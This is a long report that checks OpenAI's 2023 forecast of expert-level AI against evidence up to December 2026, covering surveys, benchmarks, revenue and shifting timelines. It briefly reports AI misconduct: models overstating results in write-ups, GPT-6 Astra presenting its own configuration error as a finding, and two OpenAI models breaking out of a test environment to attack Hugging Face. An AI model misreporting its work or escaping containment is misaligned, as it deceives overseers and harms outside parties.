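# OpenAI's May 2023 superintelligence forecast, checked as of December 2026

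## What did OpenAI predict in May 2023, and what would count as being right?

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post on how the world should govern AI systems much more capable than people. Three of OpenAI's founders signed it: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The post opens with a forecast about the next ten years, ending on 22 May 2033, and then proposes an international authority for the most powerful systems.

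OpenAI had released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, two months earlier. Altman had testified before the US Senate the week before and had called AI regulation "urgent", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that OpenAI had already asked for an international agency at the hearing.

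In one sentence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" (the skill claim) and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations" (the output claim). They joined the claims with "and", so the forecast as written is right only if both come true. AI could meet the skill claim without meeting the output claim, because the output claim requires AI to do the work in practice, which also depends on price, trust and how quickly companies change their habits.

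AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and OpenAI's post doesn't give one. The post defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI".

OpenAI proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either inside a joint project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. It also proposed that an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, oversee any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. It said researchers still needed to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which it described as an open question.

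### What the wording commits the authors to

OpenAI called the outcome only "conceivable", so its sentence will not be false even if AI has met neither claim by May 2033. Much of the press coverage left out this qualification. The Decoder wrote that AI systems "will" outperform experts in the next decade, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* carried the subtitle "OpenAI Says We Have 10 Years to Prepare". Business Insider's *ChatGPT's makers say AI could surpass humanity within the next 10 years* kept both "could" and "conceivable".

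Press coverage also distorted what OpenAI had predicted. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop* treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. DailyAI did too, and reported that the three men thought superintelligence achievable within ten years. OpenAI's sentence applied the ten years to a more modest system, one that beats experts in most fields. Such a system might count as AGI, or fall a little short of it, without being "dramatically more capable" than AGI.

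OpenAI contributed to the confusion, though, by putting the forecast directly under its definition of superintelligence and following it with a paragraph on superintelligence's power. In Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023), from a conference that month, Brockman describes superintelligence as "almost as capable as our most capable organizations", which is close to the forecast's claim about output. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published that July, said that superintelligence itself could arrive within the decade. OpenAI may well have had superintelligence in mind in May, but it is still fair to judge the forecast by the sentence the company published.

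"Expert skill level" in that sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean the level of an ordinary working professional or that of the best person alive, and in most fields those are far apart. Forecasters' definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary in the same way. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article instead sets the bar at top human performance on the vast majority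 of non-physical work tasks.

The forecast does not list the domains covered by "most domains". The count depends on whether physical trades are included, and on whether domains are academic subjects or jobs. Because "AI systems" is plural, it could mean a collection of specialised programs, each good at one thing, or copies of a single general model. This distinction matters a great deal for the output claim, because all the world's AI combined will match a large company long before any one system does.

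"Productive activity" is also vague. Value added (sales minus what a company buys from its suppliers) measures a company's own output better than sales do. Walmart had the highest sales of any company in 2023, but most of a retailer's revenue goes on goods that other firms made. There is no equally good figure for AI. The easiest number to find is what customers pay for AI services, which probably understates the value of the work, since customers tend to buy only what is worth more to them than its price.

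### A weak and a strong reading of each claim

The table takes the least and the most demanding sense that the words can reasonably bear, and gives each a test.

| Claim and reading | What it asserts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, weak | In most non-physical occupations, some AI system does the usual tasks better than a typical professional. Different systems may win in different fields. | Judges from each field compare work on real tasks without knowing who did it, and prefer the AI's in more than half of a broad list of occupations. |
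| Skill, strong | One general-purpose system beats the best people in most fields, including physical ones. | Without human help, the system outdoes leading specialists on whole projects in more than half of all occupations. |
| Output, weak | All the world's AI systems together, with people directing them, do as much work as one of the largest companies of 2023. | The value of the work that AI does worldwide in a year reaches the yearly value added of one such company. |
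| Output, strong | One system, in as many copies as it needs, does everything such a company does. People set the goals and little else. | An organisation that AI both runs and staffs produces as much in a year as one such company. |

LEAP's definition of AGI falls between the weak and strong skill readings. It covers every non-physical occupation, where OpenAI wrote only "most", and sets a higher standard within each than the weak reading does. A system that met it would satisfy the weak reading but not the strong one, which also includes physical work and compares systems with the very best people. Brockman's remarks at the conference support the strong reading of the output claim. He talked about systems that could replace whole teams and would not need to sleep, be recruited or be persuaded to work toward the same goal.

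### Judging a forecast that has no number

Forecasters usually grade a probability with a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. "Conceivable" can't be scored this way because it could mean 2% or 40%.

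Whether the possibility deserved to be taken seriously in 2023 is a separate question, and evidence from before 2033 can help answer it. OpenAI was arguing for new institutions, which take years to build, and a one-in-ten chance of AI this powerful would have been reason enough to start. If AI gets most of the way to meeting the weak readings in the first few years, the possibility was a serious one, even if AI doesn't fully meet them until 2040.

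Another test is whether the forecast went beyond what contemporaries expected, since a warning that every informed person already accepts deserves little credit as a forecast. This comparison needs some care, because Altman and his two co-authors ran one of the companies trying to make the forecast come true. The Algorithmic Bridge warned Altman against trying to fulfil his own prophecy too early. All three knew more than outsiders about what was coming, and they also had a commercial interest in people believing it.

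### What AI researchers expected

The best record of expert opinion at the time is a survey that the research project AI Impacts ran in October 2023, five months after the post, as it had in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues.

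The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Each of the 1,714 people who got this question gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, before ChatGPT, the 50% date had been 2060.

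*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the survey's 25% date in the early 2030s, close to OpenAI's deadline. High-level machine intelligence is in most respects a harder target than the skill claim, because it covers every task and also requires AI to be cheaper than human workers. So researchers collectively gave about a 25% chance that something more demanding than what OpenAI had called conceivable would happen by about 2033. By this measure, the forecast was an ordinary opinion by the autumn of 2023, though it would have looked bolder next to the 2022 survey.

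Other answers in the same survey are much further from OpenAI's forecast. A separate group of 774 researchers estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is about 70 years later than the one for AI doing every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations", or may change their minds after considering particular jobs one by one. 80,000 Hours also reports a median chance of 5% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of AI doing everything.

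Even the form of the question changed the forecasts. The even-odds point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for respondents who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away for those who gave a probability for a given year. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the task and occupation questions and showing the full range of answers. That seems right, because quoting 2047 alone suggests far more agreement than there was.

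The survey's forecasts for particular tasks are more useful for judging OpenAI, because they show where researchers expected AI to struggle. They gave all but a handful of the 39 tasks at least even odds of being done by AI within ten years, including coding a payment site from scratch. The exceptions were mostly high-level research, though they also included wiring a new house, at 17 years. Researchers expected to wait 19 years for AI to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 for it to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 for it to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. So in 2023 it was fairly conventional to expect AI to pass ordinary professionals by 2033, but not to expect it to pass the best scientists by then.

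How well the sample represents the field is debatable. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% of the people contacted had replied, and suspected that researchers with little concern about AI risk had ignored the invitation. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That helps, but such a check can only compare groups on traits the surveyors already know. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern, that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

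If so, even the optimists underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 24 years earlier than the survey predicted. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next round of the AI Impacts survey, held in late 2024. Its subtitle ends "sooner than we thought", but the researchers' median date for a problem of this kind was still about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

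LEAP's results are as sensitive to wording as those of the older surveys. *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the panel's first results from 2025, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. This comes close to meeting the strong skill reading three years before OpenAI's deadline. One reader of the report objected that this summary misstates what the panel had answered.

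In April and May 2026 the panel gave much later dates for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median year for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of agreement by 2039, six years after OpenAI's deadline. The weak skill reading could come true well before then, because it requires less and because a panel may take time to agree that AGI has arrived.

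These dates may also be too late. Todd compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

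## How close is AI to exceeding experts and matching a large corporation's output?

As of early December 2026, about 35% of the way through the ten years in OpenAI's forecast, AI has solved math problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and it often matches or beats professionals on well-specified desk work. When given a client's whole project, it still usually fails to produce work worth paying for. AI companies earn far less than the largest corporations of 2023, though the work their systems do may be worth several times what customers pay for it.

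### Mathematics

The evidence for the claim about expert skill is strongest in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the run of results back to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

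Navier-Stokes and Riemann are both Millennium Prize problems, which researchers in 2023 had expected AI to need 27 years to solve. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's model proved that they can break down. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version of the problem requires the forces on the fluid to be smooth, which excludes the irregular forces that mathematicians had sometimes used to make fluids behave abnormally. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called Navier-Stokes only the second Millennium problem to be solved. It also reported rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied.

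Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. Progress had been very fast. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis, which is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. That attempt only raised the share of those zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

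Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so comparing AI with experts here doesn't require recruiting a comparison group. But a person and a model produced this proof together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams also describes a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, an unaided person will have reached the same result at about the same time.

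Expert mathematicians also explain their proofs, which AI has done badly. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages of what Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### Diagnosis and AI research

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% compared with 47%.

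The second result matters more for the skill claim because journals tend to publish cases that would stump a generalist, many of which a hospital would send to a specialist. The 33-point gap on typical cases is still large. But diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, and a simulated patient answers questions clearly and never needs a physical examination.

In two October studies of AI research, one model outperformed human experts, while two others fell far short of a method devised by humans. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended research tasks, choosing experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and drawing the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent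 a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

The studies are compatible. In TasteVal, the researchers had already chosen the problem and a way to measure success, so the model only had to search well. The models in Epoch's study had to come up with the idea themselves, and they were older than Opus 5.5.

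### Professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval comes closest to the test for the weak skill reading. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks that experienced professionals drew from their own work. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that graders rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. In March 2026, it reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Both figures include ties. OpenAI also supplies the instructions and files, so the model never has to work out what a client needs.

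AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. *AI打工大排行*, by the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), describes 240 projects in 23 fields, from 358 verified freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from July 2026. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent less than a year earlier.

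Differences in the type of work explain much of the gap between 83% and 15.8%. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce well. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, animation, audio or architectural drawings, which an agent has to make with specialist software. The freelance results also predate the strongest models of autumn 2026.

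AI models also score low on other tests of professional work. Researchers at Berkeley assembled more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations for Agents' Last Exam, and every agent they tried, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier, The College Fix reported. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3%. Safety filters lowered that score by blocking some biology and cybersecurity questions. The test was also deliberately difficult, so a low score doesn't mean a typical professional would do better.

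Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, arguing that AI will matter most in a few valuable ones. Focusing on those fields is a reasonable way to compare new models, but GDPval's broad selection is better for judging the forecast's "most domains".

### Epoch's test of its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. Staff manually score each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

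Every piece of work at that level would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to follow but drew a chart too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

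*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

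OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's result for the same model contradicts this, at least for Epoch's kind of work. But the model's complete failure is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch is also a small research organisation with demanding standards, so its results can't represent office work in general.

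### Why AI can beat experts and still fail at their jobs

Longer jobs give an AI agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. But length can't fully explain why agents fail. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish some digital art and coding jobs in minutes when a person would need hours, yet they can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

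Checking the work is probably a bigger obstacle, because an AI that can't tell good work from bad can't reliably correct its own. A mathematician can run thousands of candidate proofs through Lean and keep the one that passes, but no similar check exists for a bathroom design. For one freelance project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it with a malformed 3D model. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%.

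People in most jobs also have to decide which question to answer. In one of the 50 simulated tax engagements in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not warn her, as a good adviser would have, that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wanted.

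Benchmark scores can hide all this, because a benchmark's designers have already chosen the question and arranged the checking. Scores can also depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% when run with the organisers' standard software.

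### Physical work

Robots are much further from expert level. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. That is $230 an hour, far more than nearly any manual worker earns.

Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found rapid improvement. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system gets right at least four times in five grew from 17% to 25% over a year, then reached 43% within another three months. If the recent pace lasted another year, the top system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter of them. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and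 most of the jump came from two models that appeared within eight days of each other.

### How the count changes the verdict

Whether AI beats experts in "most domains" depends on which domains are counted. Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, 40 of them at a desk. That share is close to the 37% of US jobs that economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 could be done entirely from home. Suppose also that AI wins in 83% of desk occupations on bounded tasks, as on GDPval, and in 15.8% on whole projects, as on the Remote Labor Index, but in no physical occupation.

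For academic subjects, this estimate uses a hypothetical university with 20 departments, 12 of them scientific or technical. It assumes that AI beats experts on set questions in those 12 and in none of the others. For original research, it counts only mathematics and physics, since Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

| Domains counted | AI ahead on bounded tasks | AI ahead on whole projects |
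|---|---|---|
| 20 academic subjects | 12 (60%), a majority | 2 (10%) |
| 40 desk occupations | 33 (83%), a majority | 6 (15%) |
| 100 occupations of all kinds | 33 (33%) | 6 (6%) |

These counts are rough because an overall success rate isn't the same as a share of occupations. AI that wins 83% of comparisons could be ahead in nearly all 44 of GDPval's occupations. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures, since AI has a majority only on bounded tasks, and only if the list leaves out physical work. Even if it won in all 40 desk occupations, it would still need 11 of the 60 physical ones for a majority of the 100.

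If a job's "usual tasks" are the kind that a manager can specify in advance, the weak skill reading is close to true, and arguably true already. The strong reading is false by a wide margin.

### Comparing AI with a giant of 2023

OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was reportedly about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that rate. Walmart's sales in its 2023 fiscal year were $611 billion, about 15 times that annual rate. The gap in value added is much smaller. Walmart spent about $464 billion on the goods it sold, which leaves $148 billion, and its true value added was somewhat lower because it also bought energy, advertising and other services.

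OpenAI's annual rate is 27% of that $148 billion. Anthropic, Google and every other seller of AI would together have to earn the remaining $108 billion a year. Adding up their revenues would also count some money twice, because many software companies buy access to a lab's model and resell it inside their own products.

Revenue understates the value of AI's work when AI is cheaper than human labor. The newsletter Latent Space tested GPT-6 Astra on practical programming and judged it a capable AI engineer at under $6 an hour. If an employer would otherwise have paid a person $60 for the same work, the lab's revenue is only a tenth of the work's value. At that ratio, $40 billion of revenue would correspond to $400 billion of work. Revenue also excludes free chatbot use and the labs' own use of their models.

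The ratio can't apply to everything customers buy, though, because they also pay for entertainment, failed attempts and drafts that someone has to fix. Some of the work is worth doing only because it costs almost nothing, so valuing it at a professional's hourly rate would exaggerate its worth.

Output can also be estimated from hours of labour. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises a study Anthropic made of its own staff, whose agents were working six hours for every human hour by August 2026. At that ratio, the agents of 350,000 people would work as many hours as Walmart's 2.1 million employees. Anthropic employs far fewer than 350,000 people, and very few companies use agents so heavily. An hour of an agent's work may also produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

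AI could also match Walmart's $148 billion by helping many people a little. About 16% of US employees use AI at work every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). That is about 26 million of the country's roughly 160 million workers, so each would have to account for about $5,700 a year. If an hour of their time costs an employer $50, AI would have to save each of them a little over two hours a week. That seems achievable, even without counting anyone outside the United States. The weak output reading may therefore already be true, although nobody has measured the savings well enough to be sure.

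Productivity statistics can't show whether AI matches a large corporation's output. US output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. But a contribution the size of Walmart's, $148 billion, is only about half a percent of the US economy, and AI could have added that much over several years without it being distinguishable from ordinary variation. The economist Dean Baker found "limited evidence" of an effect on jobs in the November figures (*Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, 2026), but a contribution of that size would be easy to miss there too.

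The strong reading of the output forecast requires an organisation that AI both runs and staffs, and none exists at close to the scale of a large corporation. Even at Anthropic, people direct the agents. In an interactive session, Claude is idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond.

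## How have the timelines of OpenAI and the three authors changed since?

OpenAI is much more confident now than in 2023 that superintelligence is coming, but its predicted dates have changed less. Until the end of 2025 they ranged from about 2030 to 2035, and Altman began to suggest 2028 only in 2026. He and Brockman have also changed what they mean by AGI and superintelligence, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the new definitions. Sutskever, who has left the company, gives a range that extends to 2045.

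Altman made most of the later statements. Three are his essays *The Intelligence Age* (2024), *The Gentle Singularity* and *Ten years* (both 2025). Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) has the transcript of a speech he gave in New Delhi. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) cover remarks he made on podcasts. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. The remaining statements come from OpenAI's Superalignment announcement and a livestream by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

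| Date | Wording | Strength | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023, the original forecast | AI beats experts in most domains and matches a large corporation's output within ten years | "Conceivable" | By May 2033 |
| 5 July 2023, Superalignment | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | A possibility | By about 2030 |
| 23 September 2024, *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence "in a few thousand days" | "Possible", but "it may take longer" | 2030 to 2035 |
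| June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* | "The takeoff has started" and superintelligence is "close" | Stated as fact | None |
| 28 October 2025, livestream | An automated research intern, then an automated AI researcher; superintelligence perhaps less than a decade away | Company goals for the first two, a possibility for superintelligence | September 2026; March 2028; before October 2035 |
| 11 December 2025, *Ten years* | OpenAI will build superintelligence "in ten more years" | "Almost certain" | By December 2035 |
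| 19 February 2026, New Delhi | "Early versions of true superintelligence" in "a couple of years" | A possibility; "we could be wrong" | About early 2028 |
| July 2026, podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Stated as fact | Already here |
| 6 December 2026, podcast | "On the eve of the singularity" | Stated as fact | Soon, with no date |

### Why the dates alone mislead

If "a few thousand days" means 2,000 to 4,000, counting from 23 September 2024 gives a range from March 2030 to September 2035. The deadline of the 2023 forecast, 22 May 2033, falls on day 3,163, just past the middle of that range. The timeline for superintelligence in Altman's essay was therefore about the same as the original post's timeline for something more modest.

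In July 2023, OpenAI said superintelligence "could" arrive "this decade", and by the end of 2025 it was "almost certain" of it by December 2035. The later date doesn't show that OpenAI had become less optimistic, because OpenAI expressed much more confidence in the second forecast. A person can say that superintelligence "could" arrive by 2030 while thinking it very unlikely.

The later claim is much stronger, because it implies odds of success by May 2033 that few people would call "conceivable". For a rough calculation, suppose "almost certain" means 95%, and that OpenAI has the same chance of succeeding in each of the ten years if it hasn't already succeeded. That chance is about 26% a year, which gives a total of 89% by May 2033, almost seven and a half years in. The total is lower if the yearly chance rises over time. Spreading the 95% evenly over the ten years, for example, gives 71%.

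In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman brought the date forward. He said early versions of superintelligence could be a couple of years away, which means early 2028, about two years before the earliest date in his "few thousand days". He hedged this heavily. He also said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. That will be hard to check, because there is no agreed measure of intellectual capacity.

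### What the words mean now

In New Delhi, Altman described superintelligence more concretely than the 2023 post had. He said that at some point in its development it would run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than the best scientists. That is close to the strong reading of the skill claim. But he didn't say how much of this an early version would have to do, so OpenAI could announce an early version in 2028 that does neither.

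He had used a looser standard five months earlier. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling the German newspaper *Die Welt* that within "another couple of years" AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries that people cannot make alone, which he said would start to feel like superintelligence. The mathematical proofs of 2026 may already meet that standard, although nobody can show that people would never have found them.

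AGI has been even harder to define. During the October 2025 livestream, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He said OpenAI would aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition. That was a sensible change, because outsiders can check a specific goal more easily than a claim to have built AGI.

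OpenAI's leaders kept using the term AGI anyway. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from spring 2026, Brockman argued that text models were "going to go to AGI". He said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though he thought it would still be "jagged", or much better at some tasks than others. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, contrasted this with the view of a prominent cognitive scientist who thought AGI was nowhere close. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, Altman expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI.

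Brockman went further on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In an interview recorded before the launch, he had agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

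OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman's belief is hard to reconcile with that definition. Two months after the launch, a newer version of Astra fell short, on every task, of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

Altman's remarks about the singularity are even less informative. In July he said humanity was already in it, and in December he said humanity was about to enter it. The July remark came just after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. In December Altman also said he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029, and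 he wanted limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that a few days earlier he had called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity would know of in the universe, a strong claim that came without a test.

The statements show a large rise in confidence and a smaller move toward earlier dates, nearly all of it in 2026. Some of that move is probably real, given how quickly AI advanced that year, but it is impossible to say how much because Altman and Brockman were no longer forecasting quite the same thing.

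### The research-intern goal

OpenAI made its most specific forecast in the October 2025 livestream, and the deadline for its first part has passed. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

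By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running coding agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

These figures measure effort and are weak evidence of results. A researcher who runs four agents all day and throws away the work of three has still used four agent-workdays. Jungco (2026) warns in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that the ratio may sound like three additional researchers for each human one. OpenAI also expects research to speed up by less than its metrics suggest, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate will hold it back.

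Success rates are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, on both easier and harder tasks. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so agents presumably need even more help with tasks that take a skilled researcher several days.

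People also still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. This is consistent with the word "intern" and with Epoch AI's finding that an OpenAI model fell far short when it had to invent a training method itself.

Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade itself. OpenAI probably reached the goal as defined, since other evidence suggests that agents can do well-specified technical work under supervision. But the definition was very easy to meet, because it doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

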